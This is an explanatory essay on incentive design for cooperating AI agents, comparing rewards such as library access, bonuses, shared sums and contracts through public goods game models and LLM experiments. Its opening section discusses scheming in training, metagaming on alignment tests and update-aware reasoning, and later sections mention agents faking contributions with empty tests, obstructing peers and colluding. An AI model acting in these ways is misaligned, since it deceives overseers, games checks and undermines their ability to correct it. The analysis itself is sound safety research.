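Entry-seekers in Salahshour's model do not plan and spread only by leaving more offspring. A language model could arrive at the same behaviour by reasoning, without generations of selection. If it learns from its instructions or notes that agents who write tests get into the library, a model that aims to maximise its own result could write tests to get in and then immediately free ride.

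A strategic entry-seeker would also be more flexible than a C1D2 player, which free rides in every second game, even when it is alone and loses by doing so. At r2 = 3.8, a strategic agent would do better to contribute in a team of up to three and free ride in a larger one. A developer who tested it in a team of three would see it cooperate in both tasks and would wrongly expect it to cooperate in a team of ten.

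Adding more gates could hide the problem for longer. If good conduct in the library led to a third task that was valuable enough, a strategic agent would contribute in the library too and free ride in the last task. K would be high when measured over the first two tasks and would fall only when the agent had nothing further to qualify for.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) analyses a more serious version of this behaviour. He asks whether an AI system might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Such a system would have to understand that it was in training, have goals that extend beyond the current training episode, and expect good performance to serve those goals. It might expect this partly because training is less likely to change a system that scores well, so it may reach deployment with its goals intact.

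Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for goal-directed systems capable of it, if developers trained them with standard methods. Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously partly because a system with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to perform well in training, so good performance doesn't reveal which goal it has. But Carlsmith also notes that training might change a system's goals however well it performed, which would defeat the purpose of scheming. Reasoning about how to scheme also takes effort that the system could spend on the task, so training might favour systems that simply do the task.

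Entry-seeking needs this kind of long-term goal only if the developer scores the tasks separately. If one score covers both the test suite and the library, an agent that writes tests to get in is only maximising its training reward. With separate scores, the agent would need a reason to care about what happens after the episode, and each update would still make it less likely to write tests. Carlsmith's schemer is harder to remove because training rewards the behaviour it uses as cover. Rewarding agents directly for writing tests would create the same difficulty, since training would then reinforce test-writing whatever the agent's reason for it.

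Recent models reason about how developers test and train them. Researchers at OpenAI call this metagaming and found elaborate examples in some scenarios by the end of training focused on capabilities. The models were sometimes wrong. For example, a model could recognise an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it would score well by following every instruction, including dangerous ones. An agent could misjudge a gate in the same way. If it thought the library admitted agents with the best individual programs, it would skip the tests. If it thought someone was also scoring conduct inside the library, it might contribute there when free riding would have earned a higher reward.

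Højmark and Newman, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report something closer to Carlsmith's concern in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026). In transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3, they found that the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect later models through training, although the tasks did not mention training or future models. In some cases, it reasoned that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely in future. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning, and their best guess is that it grew out of metagaming and the pursuit of reward during reinforcement learning.

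The finding makes one of Carlsmith's conditions more plausible, because it shows that a current model can consider what happens beyond its current episode. It is weaker evidence about motives, because GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers shared, though Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect bad goals. The examples also concern how training might change a model, not which task it would get next, so they don't show a model cooperating in one task to be given another.

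Reasoning about how training will update it could even make a model behave more consistently across the two tasks. A model that didn't want training to turn it into a free rider might contribute to the library to prevent that, although free riding would earn it more. A model with other aims might contribute only while it believed that training was still under way, and during that time the developer would see the same behavior from both models.

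A developer could find out why agents write tests by telling a random half of them that the library is open to everybody. For those agents, writing tests would reduce their payoff by 0.82 and bring nothing in return. An agent that had been writing tests to get into the library would have reason to stop at once, whereas a habit produced by training or selection would fade only over further updates or generations. The developer would still have to watch what happens in the library, because an agent that wrote tests only to get in may be a good contributor once it is there.

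## Is access to a later task a better reward than direct payment?

A developer could pay each agent that contributes, or divide a fixed sum among the contributors, instead of offering entry to a later task, whose value depends on the other entrants. Payment is the more reliable incentive if the developer can afford it and can see who contributed. A later task may need no budget, but using it as a prize can waste most of what it could produce. In training, a payment can be just a number added to an agent's score, so the main argument against payment, its cost, no longer applies.

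### A bonus for each contributor

The simplest reward is a fixed bonus θ for every player who contributes. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024) points out that the payoff gap between contributors and defectors in a public goods game does not depend on how many of each there are. The bonus therefore has a single threshold, c(1 − r1/g), where c is the contribution cost, r1 is the multiplication factor and g is the group size. With c = 1, r1 = 1.8 and g = 10, contributors take over if θ is above 0.82 and die out if it is below.

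The total cost of bonuses rises as more agents cooperate. In *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025), an outside institution spends jθ/a to give each of j cooperators a bonus of θ, where a is the efficiency of delivery. If delivery wastes nothing, rewarding one test-writer costs just over 0.82 and rewarding ten costs just over 8.2. Fines cost less as cooperation spreads. When eight of ten agents contribute, bonuses of 0.82 cost 6.56, while fining the other two by the same amount costs 1.64 if imposing fines is equally efficient. The 2024 paper studies institutions that save money by paying only while the number of cooperators is below a set limit, which requires knowing how many players cooperate.

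### A fixed sum to divide

In the shared reward dilemma, an outside body divides a fixed sum ρ equally among the cooperators, so a lone cooperator gets all of it and ten cooperators get a tenth each. Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues analysed this dilemma in *Rewarding cooperation in social dilemmas* (2007), for groups where each player plays a prisoner's dilemma with every other player.

Dong, Sasaki and Zhang (2019), in *The competitive advantage of institutional reward*, give the equivalent thresholds for a public goods game. In groups of ten with r1 at 1.8, nobody contributes if the sum is below 0.82, and everybody does if it is above 8.2. In between, contributors settle at the share x of the population where

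ρ(1 − (1 − x)^g)/(gx) = c(1 − r1/g).

The left side is a contributor's average share of the sum. At ρ = 4, about 49 percent of the population contributes.

A shared sum is less likely than a bonus to fail if the developer misjudges how much an agent loses by contributing. Suppose an agent loses 1.64 by writing tests, not the 0.82 the developer expected. A bonus of 0.90 would then have no effect, while a shared sum of 4 would still support a contribution rate of about 22 percent.

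Cooperation rises less smoothly with the reward in games where defecting gains a player much less against cooperators than against defectors. Cuesta and colleagues measure this with the ratio of the first gain to the second, which is 1 in an ordinary public goods game. If the ratio is 0.2 and groups have ten players, their equations imply that cooperation rises with the reward to about 62 percent and then jumps to 100 percent. Just before the jump, full cooperation is already stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix of players. At still lower ratios, there is a range of rewards in which a mixed equilibrium contains fewer cooperators as the reward grows. This equilibrium is unstable and marks the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread, so a larger reward makes it easier for cooperation to spread.

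### Reward funds have the same payoffs as a second game

Players can also provide the reward themselves. *Replicator dynamics in public goods games with reward funds* (Sasaki and Unemi, 2011) studies three strategies. Defectors contribute nothing, cooperators contribute to the public good, and rewarders contribute to both the public good and a reward fund. The fund is multiplied by r2 and shared equally among everyone who contributed to the public good.

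These are the payoffs of the reward dilemma. A rewarder corresponds to C1C2, a cooperator to C1D2 and a defector to D1. Sasaki and Unemi therefore had the core of the model a decade before Salahshour, who added mutation, a second game for defectors and the analysis of consistency. The condition for the cycle, which Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, restate with separate contributions c1 and c2, is

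c1(1 − r1/g) < c2(r2 − 1).

When both contributions equal 1, this is the entry threshold of 1.82. The strategies also replace one another in the same order as in Salahshour's model.

| Reward | A lone contributor gains if | Everyone keeps contributing if | Outside cost per group at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus θ for each contributor | θ > 0.82 | θ > 0.82 | 8.2 |
| Fixed sum ρ for each group | ρ > 0.82 | ρ > 8.2 | 8.2 |
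| Reward fund or second game | r2 > 1.82 | r2 > 10 | None, if the members' work produces the return |

The cost depends on the source of the factor r2. Sasaki and colleagues compare their fund to a matching fund for charity, in which an outside source adds to what donors give. In a second game such as the code library, the members' work produces the extra value.

### Who pays

The three rewards can produce the same amount of cooperation at very different costs to the developer. At r2 = 3.8, about 38 percent of players contribute to the first game at the balance point. By the payoffs above, a fixed sum of 0.82 × 3.8, or about 3.1 per group, would achieve the same share. A sponsor who matched contributions to a reward fund would also pay about 3.1 per group. Players gain 0.61 on average in all three cases, but the library needs no sponsor.

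The developer can avoid the expense by charging the agents. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) notes, for a related game, that strategies spread in the same way whether outsiders or compulsory contributions fund the reward. A charge that everybody pays favours neither strategy. Suppose each of the ten coding agents pays just over 0.82 in advance, and those that write tests share the money. All ten then have a reason to write tests, and if they all do, each gets its payment back and gains 0.8 from the test suite. Players in the reward dilemma gain more than this at its balance point only if r2 is above about 4.9.

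The developer could also charge for the library instead of using it as a prize. If the library is open to all ten agents and r2 = 3.8, contributing leaves an agent 0.62 worse off than free riding. A refundable charge slightly above 0.62, together with the charge for tests, would make both contributions worthwhile. Each agent would then gain 3.6, compared with an average of 0.61 when the library is a prize. The charges work only if the developer can see who contributes to the library and the agents have something to pay with.

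### When a temporary reward is enough

Some shared tasks need a reward only to get started. In *Rewards and the evolution of cooperation in public good games*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) added a reward fund to a game in which the public good fails, or partly fails, unless enough players contribute. In their example, groups have five players, and a rewarder contributes 0.1 to the public good and 0.1 to the fund, which multiplies contributions by 2.5. A lone rewarder makes a net gain of 0.15 from the fund, more than the 0.1 it contributes to the public good, so rewarders can spread among defectors.

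Cooperators who don't pay into the fund then replace the rewarders, as usual. But if the public good needs all five players to contribute, a player who stops contributing saves 0.1 and loses its share of whatever the failure destroys. If that loss is greater than 0.1, everyone keeps contributing after the fund disappears. If the good needs only some of the players to contribute and failure destroys enough, the population settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors.

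By the same logic, if a release failed whenever one agent skipped its tests, free riding could ruin the library without reducing test-writing. The ordinary test suite lacks this protection because each missing test does the same small amount of damage.

Sasaki and colleagues found that a reward fund can also help punishment become established. When players who paid for fines received a larger share of the fund, they could spread from very low numbers. They eventually took over, and the reward fund vanished. If each punisher pays 0.1 for fines and every unit paid costs each offender 1.5, a lone defector among nine punishers saves 0.92 but loses 1.35 in fines. Punishment lasts only if the fines also apply to players who contribute to the public good but don't pay for punishment.

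### Mistakes, clean records and unequal rewards

Mistakes affect whether a developer should reward contributors or punish defectors. Dong and colleagues compared rewards, punishments and mixtures of the two by players' average payoff once the population had settled. Every player paid a fee to fund the incentives. In groups of four with an enhancement factor of 2, rewards alone needed a fee of 0.50 per player to produce full cooperation. A mixture could sustain full cooperation with a fee of 0.25, because a lone defector bore the entire fine. If two thirds of the budget went to rewards, the defector paid a fine of 0.33 and missed a reward of 0.17, cancelling the 0.50 it saved by defecting.

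The researchers then had players adopt a random strategy with a small probability. At 1 percent, punishment or a mixture of punishment and rewards was still best for medium budgets. At 10 percent, rewards alone gave the highest average payoff at every budget. The random switches kept producing defectors, so players kept losing money to fines, and punishment no longer kept cooperation high.

Exclusion from a valuable second game also punishes mistakes harshly. Among full cooperators at r2 = 3.8, an agent that accidentally writes no tests saves 0.82 but misses a gain of 2.80, which leaves it 1.98 worse off. Under a bonus of 0.90, the same mistake leaves it 0.08 worse off.

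A developer might require a longer record of good conduct than a single contribution. *Evolutionary branching and consistency in human cooperation* (Glaubitz, 2023) shows that this can divide a population. In its model, groups play several rounds, everyone benefits if enough members cooperate, and each player has its own probability of cooperating. Rewarding only players who cooperated in every round could split the population into volunteers who always cooperated and free riders who never did. Punishing players who defected in every round did not cause a split.

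Players can split into volunteers and free riders because an all-or-nothing reward gives little for moderate cooperation. Suppose cooperating in both of two rounds earns 4, and anything less earns nothing. A player that cooperates half the time qualifies in a quarter of cases, so it averages 1, while a volunteer who always cooperates and a free rider who never does average 2 between them. In the two-round model, if no cooperation earns nothing, a split requires the reward for cooperating twice to be more than double the reward for cooperating once. Proportional rewards don't meet this condition, so they avoid the split. A large enough all-or-nothing reward can instead make full cooperation stable, but players must already cooperate often enough to reach it. When players could base their second choice on their first, the split repeatedly collapsed and formed again.

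Unequal rewards can have a similar effect within a group. *Reward inequity can promote both public goods production and free riding* (Padget, Radford and Higginson, 2026) models animals that keep watch for predators and later receive grooming from their group. Animals that contribute equally get equal rewards, but one that contributes slightly more than average can get a disproportionately large reward. In the model, all members contributed the same amount when rewards were proportional, but disproportionate rewards led some to contribute more and others to contribute little or nothing.

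The group's average contribution could still rise with inequality. In groups of five and ten, it was highest when inequality was moderate, while in groups of 20 it kept rising over the range tested. Larger rewards did not always raise contributions. The benefit of extra grooming diminishes, so an animal that already gained a lot could save effort by contributing less. The model leaves out the cost of giving rewards, and the researchers found its results numerically for selected settings. They have not yet tested its predictions on animals.

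Admission to a library is an unequal reward if the developer ranks agents by the number of tests they write and admits the top few. This would encourage agents close to the cut-off to write more tests and discourage those far below it from writing any. Admitting every agent that meets a fixed standard would avoid this competition.

### Paying language models for their share of the work

One experiment on language models changes the payoffs of the shared task itself. *Everyone Contributes! Incentivizing Strategic Cooperation in Multi-LLM Systems* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAC-SPGG, a training method in which three small models work on a problem in turn. Each sees either the previous answer or all earlier answers, and the last model's answer counts as the team's.

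An agent's training reward has four parts: a deduction for its own computation, an equal share of the return on the team's final score, a penalty if that score is below a target, and a bonus that grows with both the agent's own score and the team's. Liang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions there is only one equilibrium, in which every agent makes an effort and the team reaches the target.

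One of those conditions removes most of the dilemma by requiring each agent's share of the return on an extra unit of quality to exceed the highest cost of producing that unit. This is like setting the enhancement factor above the group size in a public goods game. The proof therefore shows how to design a task without an incentive to free ride, but it doesn't show how to sustain cooperation when that incentive exists.

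The method improved accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Team | Answers each agent sees | GSM8K, without and with the method | MMLU, without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Previous one | 79 → 93 | 72 → 78 |
| Three different models | All earlier ones | 77 → 96 | 71 → 72 |
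| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | Previous one | 77 → 94 | 71 → 78 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | All earlier ones | 74 → 95 | 68 → 80 |

Part of the improvement in arithmetic came from recovering accuracy that was lost when the models worked in teams. Qwen3-8B alone scored 92 percent on GSM8K when its prompt included worked examples, well above any team without the method. The order of the agents also mattered. When each agent saw only the previous answer, teams that ended with the smallest model scored 66 and 71 percent on GSM8K, while teams in the other four orders scored between 91 and 95 percent.

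Liang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than free riding. They compared results with and without the whole method, which doesn't show whether the bonus, the penalty or another part made the difference. Each training episode also had only one task, so the reward never depended on access to a later one.

### Contracts between agents

The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested in *CoopEval* are closer to direct payment. The players agree on payments to one another that depend on each player's actions. No money comes from outside, and players can still choose any action from the original game.

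In the three-player public goods game, contributing leaves a player 0.5 worse off than free riding. A contract that makes each free rider pay the others more than 0.5 removes the incentive to free ride, and if everybody contributes, nobody pays. In the test-suite example, the payment would need to exceed 0.82. The models wrote the contracts, voted on them, and then decided whether to accept the winning one. In the public goods game, 94 percent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as free riding, whatever the others did.

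Contracts raised the average payoff more than the other remedies, but they did not benefit every model equally. On the study's scale, where universal cooperation scores 1, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, so some of its gain came at other players' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

After 1,000 steps of selection under replicator dynamics, the average payoff rose to between 0.99 and 1.00 with three of the remedies (contracts, mediators and repeated play), but fell to 0.02 with no remedy. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all the remedies can support cooperation among rational players, although universal defection remains an equilibrium.

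Records of past conduct, which a gate also relies on, were the least effective remedy. They worked slightly less well when the models also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. A gate avoids part of this problem because the developer acts on the record, so the other agents don't have to interpret it. But the record may do little to make entrants cooperate with one another.

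*CoopEval* does not compare these remedies with a second game or a developer's bonus, because its rules exclude rewards that add value from outside. It also leaves out dilemmas that unfold over several stages. Each combination of models played only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single match-up. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that agents could use cooperation to collude against everyone else.

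### What to observe, and how agents could cheat

Bonuses, shared sums and gates all require the developer to identify which agents contributed to the first task. A gate doesn't require the developer to know how agents behave in the second task, but refundable charges for both tasks do. MAC-SPGG requires a score for every agent's output, and contracts require someone to check what each party did and enforce payment.

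All of these rewards give agents a reason to fake a contribution. If an empty test takes 0.1 units of effort and still counts, a bonus of 0.90 gives the agent a profit of 0.80 without improving the suite. The same empty test would also give the agent access to the library. If the bonus applies to every test, the agent can keep submitting empty ones, so the developer would need to limit payments or check that the tests catch errors.

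A shared sum, unlike a fixed bonus, also gives contributors a reason to obstruct one another. When four agents divide a sum of 4, each gets 1. If one agent could prevent another's tests from counting, the remaining three would each get 1.33. Even if the suite lost those tests, the obstructing agent would lose 0.18 and still be 0.15 better off.

The main risk of using a second game as the reward is entry-seeking, but the reward can also be negative. A lone contributor among nine free riders at r2 = 3.8 gets back 0.38 of the unit it contributes, so it loses 0.62 in the library on top of the 0.82 it gave up to enter. Free riders cannot lose anything there, so the loss falls only on agents that do what the developer wants. A bonus or a share of a fixed sum may be too small to make up for what an agent loses by contributing, but it cannot be negative.

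In training, a bonus has the further advantage that an agent can receive it as soon as it takes the action that earns it. The bonus therefore works even if the training algorithm scores each task separately or gives no weight to later rewards. It also needs no budget. The amount spent on each type of reward matters mainly for deployed agents that receive something scarce, such as money or processor time.

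Using access to the second task as a reward makes most sense when the developer has to limit places in that task anyway and can't see who contributes there. Exclusion wastes less when places are limited, and the developer can't use refundable charges for the second task without seeing who contributes to it. If there is room for everyone and contributions to both tasks are visible, the developer would do better to open both and pay for contributions in each.
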